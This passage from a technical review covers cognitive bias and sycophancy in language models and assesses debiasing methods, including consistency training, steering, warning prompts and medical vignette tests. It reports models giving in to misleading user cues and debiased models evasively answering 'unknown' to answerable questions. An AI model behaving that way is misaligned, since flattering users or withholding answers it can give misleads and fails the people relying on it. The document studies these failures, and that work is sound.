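Rate matching needed 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT, but the model had to answer each version of each question 128 times, for a total of 16,384 responses. The evidence comes from one preprint, and the test questions were so hard that the models answered only 10% to 18% correctly without a cue. Many answers were therefore close to guesses, and some of the changes counted as bias could be random.

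In principle, rate matching could also work without a clean prompt, by pulling the rates for several versions of a question towards their average. It could then be used for position bias and framing, though Imran and colleagues did not test this. The result could still be wrong, because the midpoint between two biased answers is not necessarily the unbiased one, as with the votes pooled from GPT-3's two wordings.

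### Cues that are right and cues that move

A model that ignores all suggestions also ignores good ones. Gupta, Zhang and Jin measured this problem in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (October 2026). They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT, rate matching and a fourth method that matches attention patterns, which determine how much each part of the text influences the processing of another part. All four methods used the same 1,213 questions, and the models answered with only a letter and no reasoning.

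Every method made both models less likely to follow a wrong suggestion. Gupta and colleagues also tested whether correct suggestions kept their influence. They took questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue and suggested either the correct answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion on more than half of these questions. Training reduced both rates by about the same amount. Across the four methods, the drop for correct suggestions ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

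The suggestion was correct in 239 of the 1,213 training questions, or 20%, slightly worse than chance with four options. Ignoring it was therefore the right policy for that data, and the training did little to teach the models anything else. Ignoring suggestions may be the wrong policy when the user knows the subject well, but an evaluation that contains only wrong suggestions can't detect this. Gupta and colleagues also tried BCT targets that took account of whether the suggestion was correct, but this mostly made the training less effective overall.

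The effect also depended heavily on where the cue appeared. The training prompts always put the cue before the question, and when the test prompts did too, every method reduced how often the models followed wrong suggestions by 80% to 100%. When the cue came after the answer options, ACT and the attention method achieved a reduction of only 14% to 28%. With the cue at the very end of the prompt, BCT made Llama follow wrong suggestions more often than before training. Cue position mattered least for rate matching on Llama.

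Training had less effect on five held-out kinds of cue than on the trained one, and BCT barely changed Llama's response to the held-out cues. Rate matching transferred best, but for Gemma much of this apparent advantage arose because the trained model chose option D on 54% of questions when no cue was present. A model that usually answers D will seem less affected by cues that favour other letters.

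Gupta and colleagues then examined a few attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Earlier work had found that these heads already carry the cue's influence to the answer after pretraining. Resetting them to their values on the clean prompt corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused after training. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The training had therefore weakened the cue's influence without removing the pathway that carries it. This fits Itzhak and colleagues' view that fine-tuning mainly affects how a pretrained bias is expressed.

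This evidence comes from a single preprint on two small models from 2024. Chua and colleagues varied the wording and position of the cue during training, which may partly explain why their model generalised better.

### Training on right answers and on probabilities

If correct answers are available, training can reward accuracy directly. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning with cues that were equally likely to favour correct and incorrect answers. With two options, such a cue does not help predict which is right. The reward penalised following the cue but gave nothing extra for agreeing with it.

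Wang and colleagues report higher accuracy when cues were misleading and no loss when they were correct. A model trained only on the bandwagon effect also improved on appeals to authority and on distracting material. These results look better than those Gupta and colleagues found for consistency training, but the two sets are not directly comparable. A model can keep its accuracy under correct cues by solving more questions itself, even if it no longer uses the cue.

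When a question involves uncertainty, the true answer may not be the best training target. In the cab problem, a witness's report of a blue taxi makes it 41% likely that the taxi was blue. If a researcher generated 100 such cases and trained the model on the taxi's actual color, about 41 would have the target "blue" and 59 "green". The model would have to learn the probability from these noisy examples. A program that applies Bayes' rule could instead give every case the same target, a 41% probability of blue.

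*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) compares fine-tuning on the output of an optimal Bayesian model with fine-tuning on the true answers. It uses a flight recommendation task, where a model has to infer something hidden from a few observations. Training on the Bayesian output brought the model's behaviour close to Bayes' rule, closer than training on the true answers did. The middle layers of the Bayesian-trained model also came to contain quantities from Bayes' rule. Transferring these internal beliefs to the model trained on true answers gave it part of the advantage.

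This method might also reduce base-rate neglect, since the right probability is easy to compute. But recommending flights is a single task, and success on it doesn't show that the model would also answer questions about taxis or diseases correctly. The method couldn't fix the anchored advertising budget, because no formula gives the right percentage to train on.

### Training a debiasing procedure

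A third kind of training data demonstrates the steps for correcting a bias, in the hope that the model will apply them elsewhere. The two main recent examples concern social stereotypes, so they can show whether a model learns the steps but not whether the steps work on anchoring or framing.

*Debias It Yourself*, from September 2026, uses five exercises that psychologists developed to reduce prejudice in people. In one of them, the model attends to the individual rather than the group, gathers details about that person and adjusts its first judgement. Another asks it to imagine someone who contradicts the stereotype. Llama 3.3 70B wrote examples that apply these steps to biased statements, and the researchers used them in three ways:

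- **Train:** they fine-tuned a model on 500 examples, plus 100 ordinary instructions.
- **Show:** they put a description of the steps in the prompt, with or without a worked example.
- **Revise:** the model answered first and then applied the steps to its own answer.

In tests of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5 27B on five sets of questions about stereotypes, revision alone and revision combined with training were the top two methods on every model, ahead of 11 earlier methods. Training alone gave only a modest and less consistent improvement. The steps therefore helped most when the model explicitly applied them to an answer, which any user can request without fine-tuning. The steps worked fairly well without a worked example, and adding examples did not reliably help.

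The methods also reduced bias on kinds of stereotype left out of the training, by 14.8 percentage points in the best case. This is a narrower test than the one by Chua and colleagues, because someone who learns to question stereotypes about age can use almost the same steps for religion. None of the five exercises has an obvious use against an irrelevant number, since there is no individual to attend to and no stereotype to replace.

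Two of the five bias scores measure how far the model is from choosing stereotyped sentences half the time, so a model that chose at random would look unbiased on them. The researchers also tested accuracy on questions about cause and effect and on school science. Qwen3.5's accuracy stayed level or improved with nearly every version, which makes it unlikely that a general loss of ability caused the lower bias scores. Because these questions contained no planted biases, good results on them don't show that the model reasons with less bias.

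In *Self-Debias*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to make correction part of the chain of thought. They first forced models to start their reasoning with a stereotype, for example that a chief executive needs to be dominant and so the male candidate fits better. In 11.8% to 32.6% of cases the models wrote something like "Wait" or "But", yet they usually went on to justify the stereotype. Claude Sonnet behaved similarly when it called the analyst's narrow interval suspicious but still relied on the figure.

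Feng and colleagues trained a model to correct bias by first fine-tuning it on biased responses paired with corrected ones. They then trained it to prefer the corrected reasoning from the point where the stereotype appeared, leaving the earlier steps alone. Finally, the model generated new corrections, and the researchers kept those whose conclusions stayed the same over several revisions. The table compares the results with Qwen3-8B. The first column of scores is the average over six sets of questions about social bias.

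| Model | Social bias | School science | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.8 | 83.7 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, told to correct its answer | 57.7 | 81.7 | 84.4 |
| After the first stage | 77.6 | 92.9 | 86.2 |
| After all three stages | 78.8 | 93.1 | 87.6 |
| After all three stages, told to correct its answer | 79.1 | 93.0 | 89.5 |

Without the training, asking Qwen3-8B to correct its answers made them much worse, as it did for the older models that reviewed their own answers to mathematics problems. After the training, the same request did no harm on the bias questions and helped slightly in mathematics. This result is the most relevant to reasoning biases because it suggests that a model can learn to revise its answers without making good ones worse.

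The improvement in bias is modest, at four percentage points, and most of it came from the first stage, which is ordinary fine-tuning on corrected examples. Performance on school science questions improved by more than nine points, although those questions have nothing to do with stereotypes. The training may therefore have made the model better at multiple-choice questions in general, which could explain some of the gain on the bias questions. A control model with the same amount of fine-tuning on unrelated questions, like the one Chua and colleagues used, would help to separate the two effects.

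## When does an intervention shift errors instead of removing them?

A bias score can improve because the model has swapped one error for another. Four kinds of shift occur in practice:

- Overcorrection pushes answers past the unbiased point into the opposite error. In the university-admissions tests by Echterhoff and colleagues, GPT-3.5 admitted more students under the "admit" wording than under the "reject" wording, but fewer once it had rewritten the questions.
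- A new bias takes the place of the old one. Imran and colleagues used consistency training to make gpt-oss-20b resist arguments for wrong answers, and the model became more likely to stick with a wrong answer that it appeared to have given already.
- The model declines to judge. After a warning about stereotypes of old people, it may answer "cannot be determined" when asked which of two men forgot an appointment, even though the text names him.
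- The model loses accuracy on questions that contained no bias. In the tests by Lyu and colleagues, GPT-4o became much less accurate on clean healthcare questions when it rewrote them first.

Ordinary training might also cause overcorrection, which Kraishan suggests as a reason for the reversed framing effect in recent models.

### The cost of ignoring a useful cue

A model is right to completely ignore an anchor from a random number generator, but a colleague's estimate usually deserves some weight, and the bias is giving it too much.

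Suppose a model forecasts a shop's sales by combining its own calculation with a colleague's estimate. Both are right on average, their errors are independent, and each error has a standard deviation of 10. If the colleague's estimate gets weight *w* and the model's own gets 1 − *w*, the standard deviation of the combined error is

10 × √(*w*² + (1 − *w*)²)

Equal weights give an error of 7.1. A model that gives the colleague too much weight, at 80%, has an error of 8.2. If a warning then makes it ignore the colleague, the error rises to 10, but a benchmark that counts any influence of the colleague as bias would give the model a perfect score.

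The result depends on how reliable the cue is. If the model's own errors have standard deviation σ₁ and the colleague's have σ₂, the best weight for the colleague is

*w*\* = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

and ignoring the colleague is better than overusing the estimate only when the model was giving it more than twice *w*\*. When both are equally reliable, twice *w*\* is 100%, so neglect is never better than overuse. If the colleague's errors have a standard deviation of 20, the best weight is 20%, and neglect is better than any weight above 40%. Someone who writes a warning rarely knows these figures.

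*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a model to resist pressure also makes it ignore evidence. A model first answered a question. If the answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?", and the researchers recorded how often the model gave in. If the answer was wrong, the user supplied a note with evidence for the right answer, and the researchers recorded how often the model corrected itself. They then fine-tuned four small open models with preference training. The "resist pressure" training rewarded keeping a right answer, and the "both" training also rewarded correcting a wrong one.

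The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. In a good result, giving in falls and correcting rises.

| Questions | Gives in, after "resist pressure" | Corrects itself, after "resist pressure" | Gives in, after "both" | Corrects itself, after "both" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Facts about obscure people and things | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
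| Fact checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Numerical reasoning | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On the fact-checking questions, the training reduced justified corrections by more than it increased resistance, so a test of resistance alone would have made the training look like a clear success. Corrections fell by a similar amount, 48.9 points, when the user presented the same evidence as a personal opinion.

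Training to resist pressure made three of the four models give in less often on all four sets of questions. In 9 of these 12 cases, the models also corrected themselves less often under at least one presentation of the evidence, sometimes by only a few points. The fourth model, Qwen3 8B, rarely gave in before the training and did so more often afterwards. Ma and colleagues also found that many of the same internal components drive both giving in and self-correction, which may explain why weakening one tends to weaken the other. Training models both to resist pressure and to correct themselves helped, but did not solve the problem for every model and set of questions.

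### "Unknown" in place of an answer

The best evidence on evasive answers comes from tests of debiasing prompts for social stereotypes. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) used BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions. "Unknown" is the correct answer when a question lacks the information needed to answer it, and wrong otherwise.

The table shows results on the answerable questions with no debiasing, with a short debiasing phrase added to the prompt, and with instructions to reason step by step about bias.

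| Model | Debiasing | Bias score | Correct | "Unknown" | Other wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | none | 1.87 | 89.13% | 7.08% | 3.79% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | phrase | 5.95 | 52.65% | 44.49% | 2.86% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | reasoning | 1.49 | 71.45% | 26.83% | 1.72% |
| Mistral 7B | none | 4.69 | 77.30% | 13.40% | 9.30% |
| Mistral 7B | phrase | 3.10 | 17.12% | 77.08% | 5.80% |
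| Mistral 7B | reasoning | 4.84 | 37.12% | 54.32% | 8.56% |
| Llama 2 7B | none | 2.39 | 43.96% | 31.21% | 24.83% |
| Llama 2 7B | phrase | 1.51 | 33.25% | 42.35% | 24.40% |
| Llama 2 7B | reasoning | 1.64 | 32.71% | 43.34% | 23.95% |

With the phrase, Mistral's bias score improved from 4.69 to 3.10 while its share of correct answers fell by 60 percentage points. The formula explains how both can happen:

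bias score = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1

A model that gives 100 definite answers, 52 of them stereotyped, scores 0.04, or 4% on the scale in the table. The score does not depend on how many other questions the model answers with "unknown".

The phrase raised accuracy on the unanswerable questions from 78.6% to 93.2% for GPT-3.5 and from 35.9% to 90.0% for Mistral. But with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, overall accuracy would fall from 84% to 73% for GPT-3.5 and from 57% to 54% for Mistral.

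Removing "unknown" from the options helps show whether a model has lost the ability to answer or is choosing "unknown" when it could answer correctly. Without that option, the phrase lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on answerable questions only from 92.2% to 87.8%, so most of its earlier loss came from choosing "unknown". Mistral's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 66.4%, which suggests that the phrase also made it worse at identifying the right answer.

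These models are several generations old, but *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports the same pattern on BBQ, where accuracy rose on unanswerable questions and fell sharply on answerable ones.

### Trading one bias for another

An intervention aimed at one bias can also make others worse. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) targeted stereotypes about gender, race, religion and profession one at a time, then measured all four. It tested ten open models with up to 7 billion parameters and four techniques: a debiasing prompt, an edit to the model's parameters, and two ways of changing the model's internal activity while it runs.

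The debiasing techniques tested sometimes reduced the targeted stereotype, but they frequently strengthened another one or made the model less coherent. Each test question offered a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated sentence as the continuation of a text. The researchers detected a general loss of coherence by measuring how often models gave the unrelated sentence the highest probability.

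Such spillover is avoidable. In *Debias It Yourself*, bias also fell for types of stereotype that the training didn't cover, and the best results combined an average bias of 2% with 90% accuracy on reasoning questions. Teaching a general procedure may carry over better than targeting gender or race directly, although the two studies used different models and tests.

### Debiasing prompts in *CogBias*

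*CogBias*, from April 2026, compares debiasing prompts across four families of bias in GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, all released in 2024. The judgement tests cover the 30 biases in the collection by Malberg and colleagues. In the information-processing tests, a model chooses between two AI-written answers, shown in both orders. The social tests use the unanswerable questions from BBQ, and the response tests use opinion-survey questions, such as whether living standards will improve.

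Before any intervention, the models were biased in every family. For example, the order of the two AI-written answers determined the choice in 30% of comparisons for GPT-4o mini, 56% for Llama and 66% for Qwen. The researchers then added instructions suited to each family, such as "base your decision only on the objective facts". The table shows the average change across the three models.

| Family | What the score measures | Change in points |
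| --- | --- | --- |
| Judgement | agreement with the control answer | −4.4 |
| Information processing | agreement with a reference ranking | −1.1 |
| Information processing | position independence | −0.9 |
| Social | answering "cannot be determined" | +5.9 |
| Response | position independence | +40.5 |

The researchers conclude that debiasing prompts work well for response biases and backfire for judgement biases. Both conclusions depend on how they scored the answers.

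For the response family, the score is

position independence = 1 − 2 × |*p* − 0.5|

where *p* is how often the model chooses the first option. The models chose it 78.1% of the time on average, compared with 36.8% for random choice. But the debiased prompt also shuffled the options, and this could raise the score on its own. Suppose a model sincerely believes that living standards will get better and has no position bias. If "get better" always comes first among three options, *p* is 100% and the score is 0. If a program shuffles the options, *p* falls to about 33% and the score rises to 0.67, although the model has not changed.

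The formula also gives its highest score to a model that picks the first option half the time, while random choice would score only 0.74. In the information-processing family, telling the models that order was irrelevant barely changed their position independence. Shuffling may therefore account for much of the 40.5-point gain.

The social gain is also easy to explain, because the debiasing prompt told the model to say "Unknown" if unsure, and "Cannot be determined" was the correct answer to every scored question. No answerable questions were scored, so the gain could reflect either better judgement or the evasion that Yang and colleagues found.

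For judgement, "accuracy" means that the model gave the same answer to the treatment and control prompts. Average accuracy fell by 4.4 points, but the effect varied widely between biases.

| Bias | What it is | Before | With debiasing prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illusion of control | overestimating one's influence on an outcome | 16.5% | 24.2% |
| Framing effect | following the positive or negative wording | 17.7% | 24.3% |
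| Risk compensation | taking more risk after a safety measure | 35.6% | 41.4% |
| Halo effect | letting one good quality colour the whole judgement | 57.9% | 44.6% |
| Mental accounting | treating money differently depending on its source or purpose | 33.4% | 16.8% |
| Disposition effect | selling investments that rose, keeping those that fell | 82.4% | 62.8% |
| Hyperbolic discounting | giving too much weight to immediate rewards | 42.8% | 21.8% |

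The researchers suggest that the prompt interferes with useful rules of thumb in financial and time-related decisions. It may instead have changed the models' answers in general. The control answers seem to come from prompts without the debiasing instruction. If a model chose 60% on both the control and treatment versions of a question, it would count as accurate. If the instruction moved both answers to 40%, they would still agree with each other, but the new treatment answer of 40% would be compared with the old control answer of 60%. A fairer test would add the instruction to both prompts.

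A match can also be the wrong response. On the planning-fallacy and risk-compensation questions, for example, the treatment prompt adds information that may rightly change the answer. The fall in accuracy therefore shows that the prompt changed the answers, but not that it made them more biased.

### How activation steering works

Activation steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its parameters or the prompt. As the model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a behaviour, then shift the hidden state in the opposite direction.

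For *CogBias*, the researchers collected hidden states from Llama and Qwen on between 214 and 3,000 pairs of prompts per family. They calculated a steering direction by subtracting averages:

**v** = average hidden state on biased prompts − average hidden state on control prompts

They scaled **v** to a length of one and, while the model was answering, replaced each hidden state **h** at a chosen layer with

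**h**′ = **h** − α**v**

where α sets the strength of the intervention.

A simple classifier could tell apart the hidden states of the two kinds of prompt with over 99% accuracy, even at the earliest layers. The researchers recognised that it was probably detecting the debiasing instruction, which only the control prompts contained. They therefore gave both versions guidance text of the same form, describing a mental shortcut as useful in one and unreliable in the other. The classifier still averaged 97.8% accuracy.

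This design is better, but the two guidance texts still use different words. Accuracy on the judgement prompts averaged 99.8% over the 80 layers, so it must have been high even in the earliest layers, which the researchers treat as a warning sign. The direction may represent the difference between two instructions rather than between a biased and an unbiased judgement.

High classification accuracy does not guarantee that steering will work. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful link between how far apart the hidden states were and how well steering worked. Average effects can also hide reversals. According to *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that steering directions built from averages push behaviour the wrong way on 30% to 50% of inputs.

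### Bias reduction and lost ability

At the best settings, steering reduced the bias score by 26% to 32%, based on 100 questions per family. Across 25 general benchmarks, steering changed Llama's average score by less than one point, but lowered Qwen's by 19.0 points when it targeted judgement biases and by 10.8 when it targeted information-processing biases.

Llama was tested on the general benchmarks at α = 0.1, where its bias score fell by only 5 to 9 points. The largest bias reductions required α between 1.6 and 3.0, so the results do not show that Llama kept its abilities while its bias fell by over a quarter. In a preliminary test with ten elementary questions, such as the capital of France, accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% at α = 0.5 and to zero at 1.0 and above.

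Qwen's losses occurred at α values of 2.2 and 1.8, also below the settings that produced its largest reductions in those two families. Several benchmarks had baseline scores near zero, probably because of formatting problems. Those scores could not fall much further, so the averages may understate the damage.

In the preliminary runs, stronger steering brought the bias score to zero in every family, but it also left the model unable to name the capital of France. The zero scores therefore don't show that the model learned to judge fairly. The scoring rule for the social questions counts an answer as biased only if it makes a definite judgement, so meaningless text would pass as unbiased.

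### Steering in random directions

If **v** represents a specific bias, subtracting it should reduce that bias more than subtracting a random direction of the same length. The researchers tested this with 100 random directions at α = 1.5. The table shows how much the bias score, which ranges from 0 to 1, fell.

| Family | Llama, learned direction | Llama, random | Qwen, learned direction | Qwen, random |
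| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judgement | 0.121 | 0.111 | 0.120 | 0.123 |
| Information processing | 0.116 | 0.087 | 0.117 | 0.100 |
| Social | 0.118 | 0.100 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| Response | 0.130 | 0.145 | 0.120 | 0.122 |

None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and the random directions did slightly better in three. On average, they achieved about 94% of the reduction. A direction learned from one family also worked almost as well on the other families, with an average fall of 0.13, compared with 0.14 on its own family.

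The advantage of the learned directions reversed in three of eight comparisons, which weakens the researchers' argument that the advantage is small but consistent and that the directions therefore capture something about bias. The control also removes most of the support for the claim that steering suppressed a specific bias, because almost all of the measured reduction came from disturbing the model. A disturbance can change an answer without making it more accurate.

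Steering can work better than this. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model answered correctly without a cue. They built each steering direction by comparing the model's hidden states when a cue made it switch to a wrong answer with those when it resisted the cue. In five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, subtracting the direction restored the right answer in 7% to 20% of the cases where a cue had made the model switch. Subtracting a random direction did so in less than 5%.

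The scoring probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. In *CogBias*, an answer only had to stop meeting the definition of bias, whereas Gupta and colleagues required the model to return to the correct option. Random disruption can easily do the first but rarely does the second.

Steering can also make correct answers wrong. At the chosen strength, at least 90% of correct answers stayed correct. If a cue made 500 of 1,000 otherwise correct answers wrong, steering would restore between 35 and 100 of them and could spoil up to 50 of the other 500, so it could add more errors than it removes.

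Subtracting a bias direction could also strengthen a different bias. In Llama, the direction for following a user's suggestion is partly opposite to the direction for sticking to a planted answer, so subtracting one adds some of the other. The researchers did not report whether this changes the model's answers.

### Measurements that would expose a shift

Measuring each bias with a signed score before and after the intervention can reveal overcorrection. In the admissions example, only the sign shows that the framing effect reversed. But when a cue is sometimes useful, a score of zero may mean that the model ignores it even when it should follow it, so the test also needs cases where following the cue is correct.

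*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) includes such a test. The researchers took 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly, added a user's tentative suggestion of the right answer and counted how often the model accepted it. Training that only made models sceptical led them to reject correct information. With chain-of-thought prompting, Llama 2 accepted 75.2% of the correct suggestions, but this prompting also did poorly at resisting wrong ones. A model that always agreed would accept every correct suggestion, so both rates have to be measured.

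Testing an intervention on clean prompts shows whether it harms answers to questions that had no bias to remove. The sample has to be large enough to detect a modest loss. GPT-4o scored three points lower on 100 clean questions with the iterative rewriting method. Even if only three answers changed, all from right to wrong, chance alone would produce that pattern one time in eight. Repeating the clean prompts also shows whether answers have become less stable, which could partly explain why model judges became less consistent in debates.

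Testing on held-out biases can reveal a new bias if the tests include cues whose influence the intervention might strengthen, such as the planted answers in the tests by Imran and colleagues. An average over several held-out biases is not enough, because a large improvement on one can hide a worse result on another.

Evaluations need to report refusal rates separately for answerable and unanswerable questions, because declining to answer is correct only when the question is unanswerable. They also need to count unreadable answers separately, so that a broken model is not mistaken for an unbiased one.

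## How well do these techniques work on medical decisions?

Several of these techniques can be compared within medicine, using physicians' answers as a reference. Most of the tests use short descriptions of patients, called vignettes. Researchers used vignettes to study bias in physicians long before language models existed. *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* (Saposnik, Redelmeier and colleagues, 2016) reviews that work back to 1980.

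To build a biased vignette, researchers write a case with one most probable diagnosis and add a detail that suggests a different one. *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, by Nadkarni and Omar, gives the example of a 22-year-old man who has had fever, cough and aching muscles for five days, most probably from an ordinary respiratory infection. The biased version adds that he came back from Nigeria about a week earlier, which suggests malaria. Both versions offer the same four diagnoses, and choosing malaria counts as the biased error.

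Other vignettes have no agreed right answer, so a model errs when its recommendations differ between two versions with the same clinical facts. In *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence* (2024), Wang and Redelmeier tested for ten biases this way. GPT-4 was strongly susceptible to nine of them, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*.

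### Reasoning models and 2,507 physicians

*Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios* put ten such scenarios to reasoning models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google. The study used three measures. Bias was the difference between a model's responses to the versions of a scenario. Deviance was the difference between the model's responses and those of 2,507 physicians. Intransigence was a lack of variety in the responses, measured by Shannon entropy:

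*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of responses that recommend option *i*. With two options, an even split gives an entropy of 1, a 90/10 split gives 0.47, and unanimous responses give 0, so low entropy means high intransigence.

One model avoided six of the ten biases, but its recommendations were intransigent. Four biases persisted across the models:

- the post hoc fallacy (taking an earlier event for the cause of a later one)
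- the decoy effect (preferring an option because a similar but worse one is next to it)
- Occam's razor (looking for a single diagnosis when the patient may have two)
- hindsight bias

The models' responses also differed significantly from the physicians' in all ten scenarios.

Intransigence alone can lower the bias score, as it would for a program that always picks the same option. Deviance doesn't show whether the model's fixed answer is a good one, because the physicians used for comparison are biased themselves. For example, if 60% of physicians recommend an operation when they read its survival rate and 40% when they read its death rate, a model that always recommends it differs from them by 40 points in the first version and 60 in the second. Still, the finding suggests that reasoning can make a model stick to one answer more often without making it consider the decision more carefully.

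### Exam questions with a misleading hint

The best-known medical test of debiasing prompts is BiasMedQA, from Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*. They took 1,273 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam and added a sentence favouring a wrong answer, with a different sentence for each of seven biases. For recency bias, they told the model that it had recently given a similar patient that diagnosis. For frequency bias, they told it that doctors most often give that diagnosis in such cases, and for false consensus, that it believed most of its colleagues would choose that answer. The models had to respond with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing first.

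GPT-4 answered 72.7% of the original questions correctly, and its accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points on average when a hint was present. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 17.8 points from 49.7%, and Llama 2 70B's fell by 20.1 points. The false-consensus hint lowered accuracy the most, by an average of 24.9 points across the six models tested, compared with 8.1 points for the hint with the smallest effect.

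Schmidgall and colleagues then tried a short warning about the bias, an example of a wrong answer caused by it, and a pair of examples, one wrong and one right. The warning recovered 3.5 to 6.5 points in five of the six models and nothing in the sixth. For GPT-3.5, the recovery was about a third of the loss. The pair of examples helped GPT-4 most, but it lowered Llama 2's average by a further 4.1 points, probably because the longer prompt strained the limit on how much text that model could handle.

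With the pair of examples, GPT-4 scored 75.2% on the biased questions, higher than its 72.7% on the originals. The examples may have improved its answers in general, but they may also have taught it to rule out the hinted option, because the hint was always wrong, as it was in the healthcare questions used by Lyu and colleagues.

All six models are obsolete. *HALF* (2025) repeated the test, without the remedies, on models from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored 92.5% on neutral questions and lost only 1.9 points on average when hints were added. GPT-4.1 scored 87.5% but lost over 9 points to the frequency hint and to one about the hospital's usual practice. DeepSeek V3 lost 25.1 points to the frequency hint, more than the older models had lost on average. Newer models therefore answer neutral medical questions more accurately, but hints still easily mislead some of them.

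*LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases*, a preprint from June 2025, gives a closer test than the o4-mini result of whether reasoning protects a model. It compared Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B with reasoning versions of the same models. The reasoning versions had about four times the odds of a correct answer overall, but neither consistently resisted the hints. The reasoning version of Llama was more vulnerable than the ordinary one to several hints, including frequency and recency. Kraishan likewise found that longer reasoning did not lower bias on business decisions.

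Prompts worked better than reasoning in the same study. An instruction to counteract cognitive bias multiplied the odds of a biased response by 0.6 in both models, and examples of biased responses multiplied them by 0.1 for Llama and 0.25 for Qwen. If a model gave the biased answer 30% of the time, the instruction would lower that rate to about 20%, and the examples would lower it to about 4% for Llama or 10% for Qwen. Examples were the least reliable remedy in the university-admissions tests by Echterhoff and colleagues. They may have worked better in this study because the examples and the test questions have the same form and both contain a wrong hint.

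### General and specific warnings

A general warning did little to reduce bias in treatment decisions. Wang and Redelmeier (2025), in *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases*, asked an OpenAI model to keep in mind "cognitive biases and other pitfalls of reasoning" while it answered ten clinical cases. The responses became 50% longer and discussed cognitive biases more than 100 times as often, but overall bias fell by only 6.9% and no bias disappeared. A physician could easily have mistaken the longer responses for more careful ones.

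Nadkarni and Omar tested a much more specific warning on 22 models in June 2026. It told the model to prioritise how common each condition is, and to treat details such as travel, animal exposure and family history as non-decisive unless they materially changed the probability. Another prompt asked for the opposite, telling the model to give substantial weight to signs of rare or serious disease. The researchers switched reasoning off. The table shows results over 100 cases for a panel of 20 models and for three of the strongest models of the time, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. (Gemini 3.1 Pro was in both groups.)

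| Models | Prompt | Chooses suggested diagnosis, no cue | Chooses suggested diagnosis, cue | Correct, no cue | Correct, cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panel of 20 | neutral | 23.1% | 57.9% | 61.2% | 35.4% |
| Panel of 20 | warning | 16.7% | 35.1% | 69.6% | 57.1% |
| Panel of 20 | watch for rare disease | 48.1% | 75.1% | 35.1% | 18.9% |
| Three strongest | neutral | 22.6% | 50.7% | 65.2% | 44.7% |
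| Three strongest | warning | 15.9% | 25.6% | 72.8% | 68.5% |
| Three strongest | watch for rare disease | 42.2% | 73.5% | 42.7% | 23.5% |

For the three strongest models, the warning reduced the accuracy lost to the cue from 20.5 points to 4.3. Claude Opus 4.8 lost none, scoring 74.8% without the cue and 75.0% with it. These are among the largest gains from a warning in any field, and accuracy also rose on cases without the cue. But the warning named the kinds of detail the researchers had planted, and the common diagnosis was always correct. The test included no patients whose travel history did point to malaria, so it could not show whether the warning made models miss them.

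A rule that favours common diagnoses could also be dangerous in practice. A doctor may think malaria unlikely and still test for it, because missing it can be fatal. The only question in the vignettes is which diagnosis is most probable, so a wrong answer could mean either that the model misjudged the probability or that it named a more dangerous disease as a precaution.

The study also compared the models with 47 clinicians, some of them medical students, on 21 of the cases. Every model did worse than the clinicians. With the cue present and a neutral prompt, the clinicians chose the suggested diagnosis 27.8% of the time, compared with 84.9% for all the models together and 59.4% for the three strongest.

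However, the 21 cases overstate how easily the cue sways the models in general. On those cases, it made the three strongest models choose the suggested diagnosis 59 percentage points more often, but over all 100 cases the increase was only 28 points. The answer key is also open to doubt. Nadkarni and Omar support it by noting that the clinicians chose the intended diagnosis 86.3% of the time without the cue, but this doesn't settle whether the cue should change the diagnosis. With the cue, only 54.6% of the clinicians' responses matched the key. The results come from a single preprint, and its clinician data are interim.

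### Patients who have diagnosed themselves

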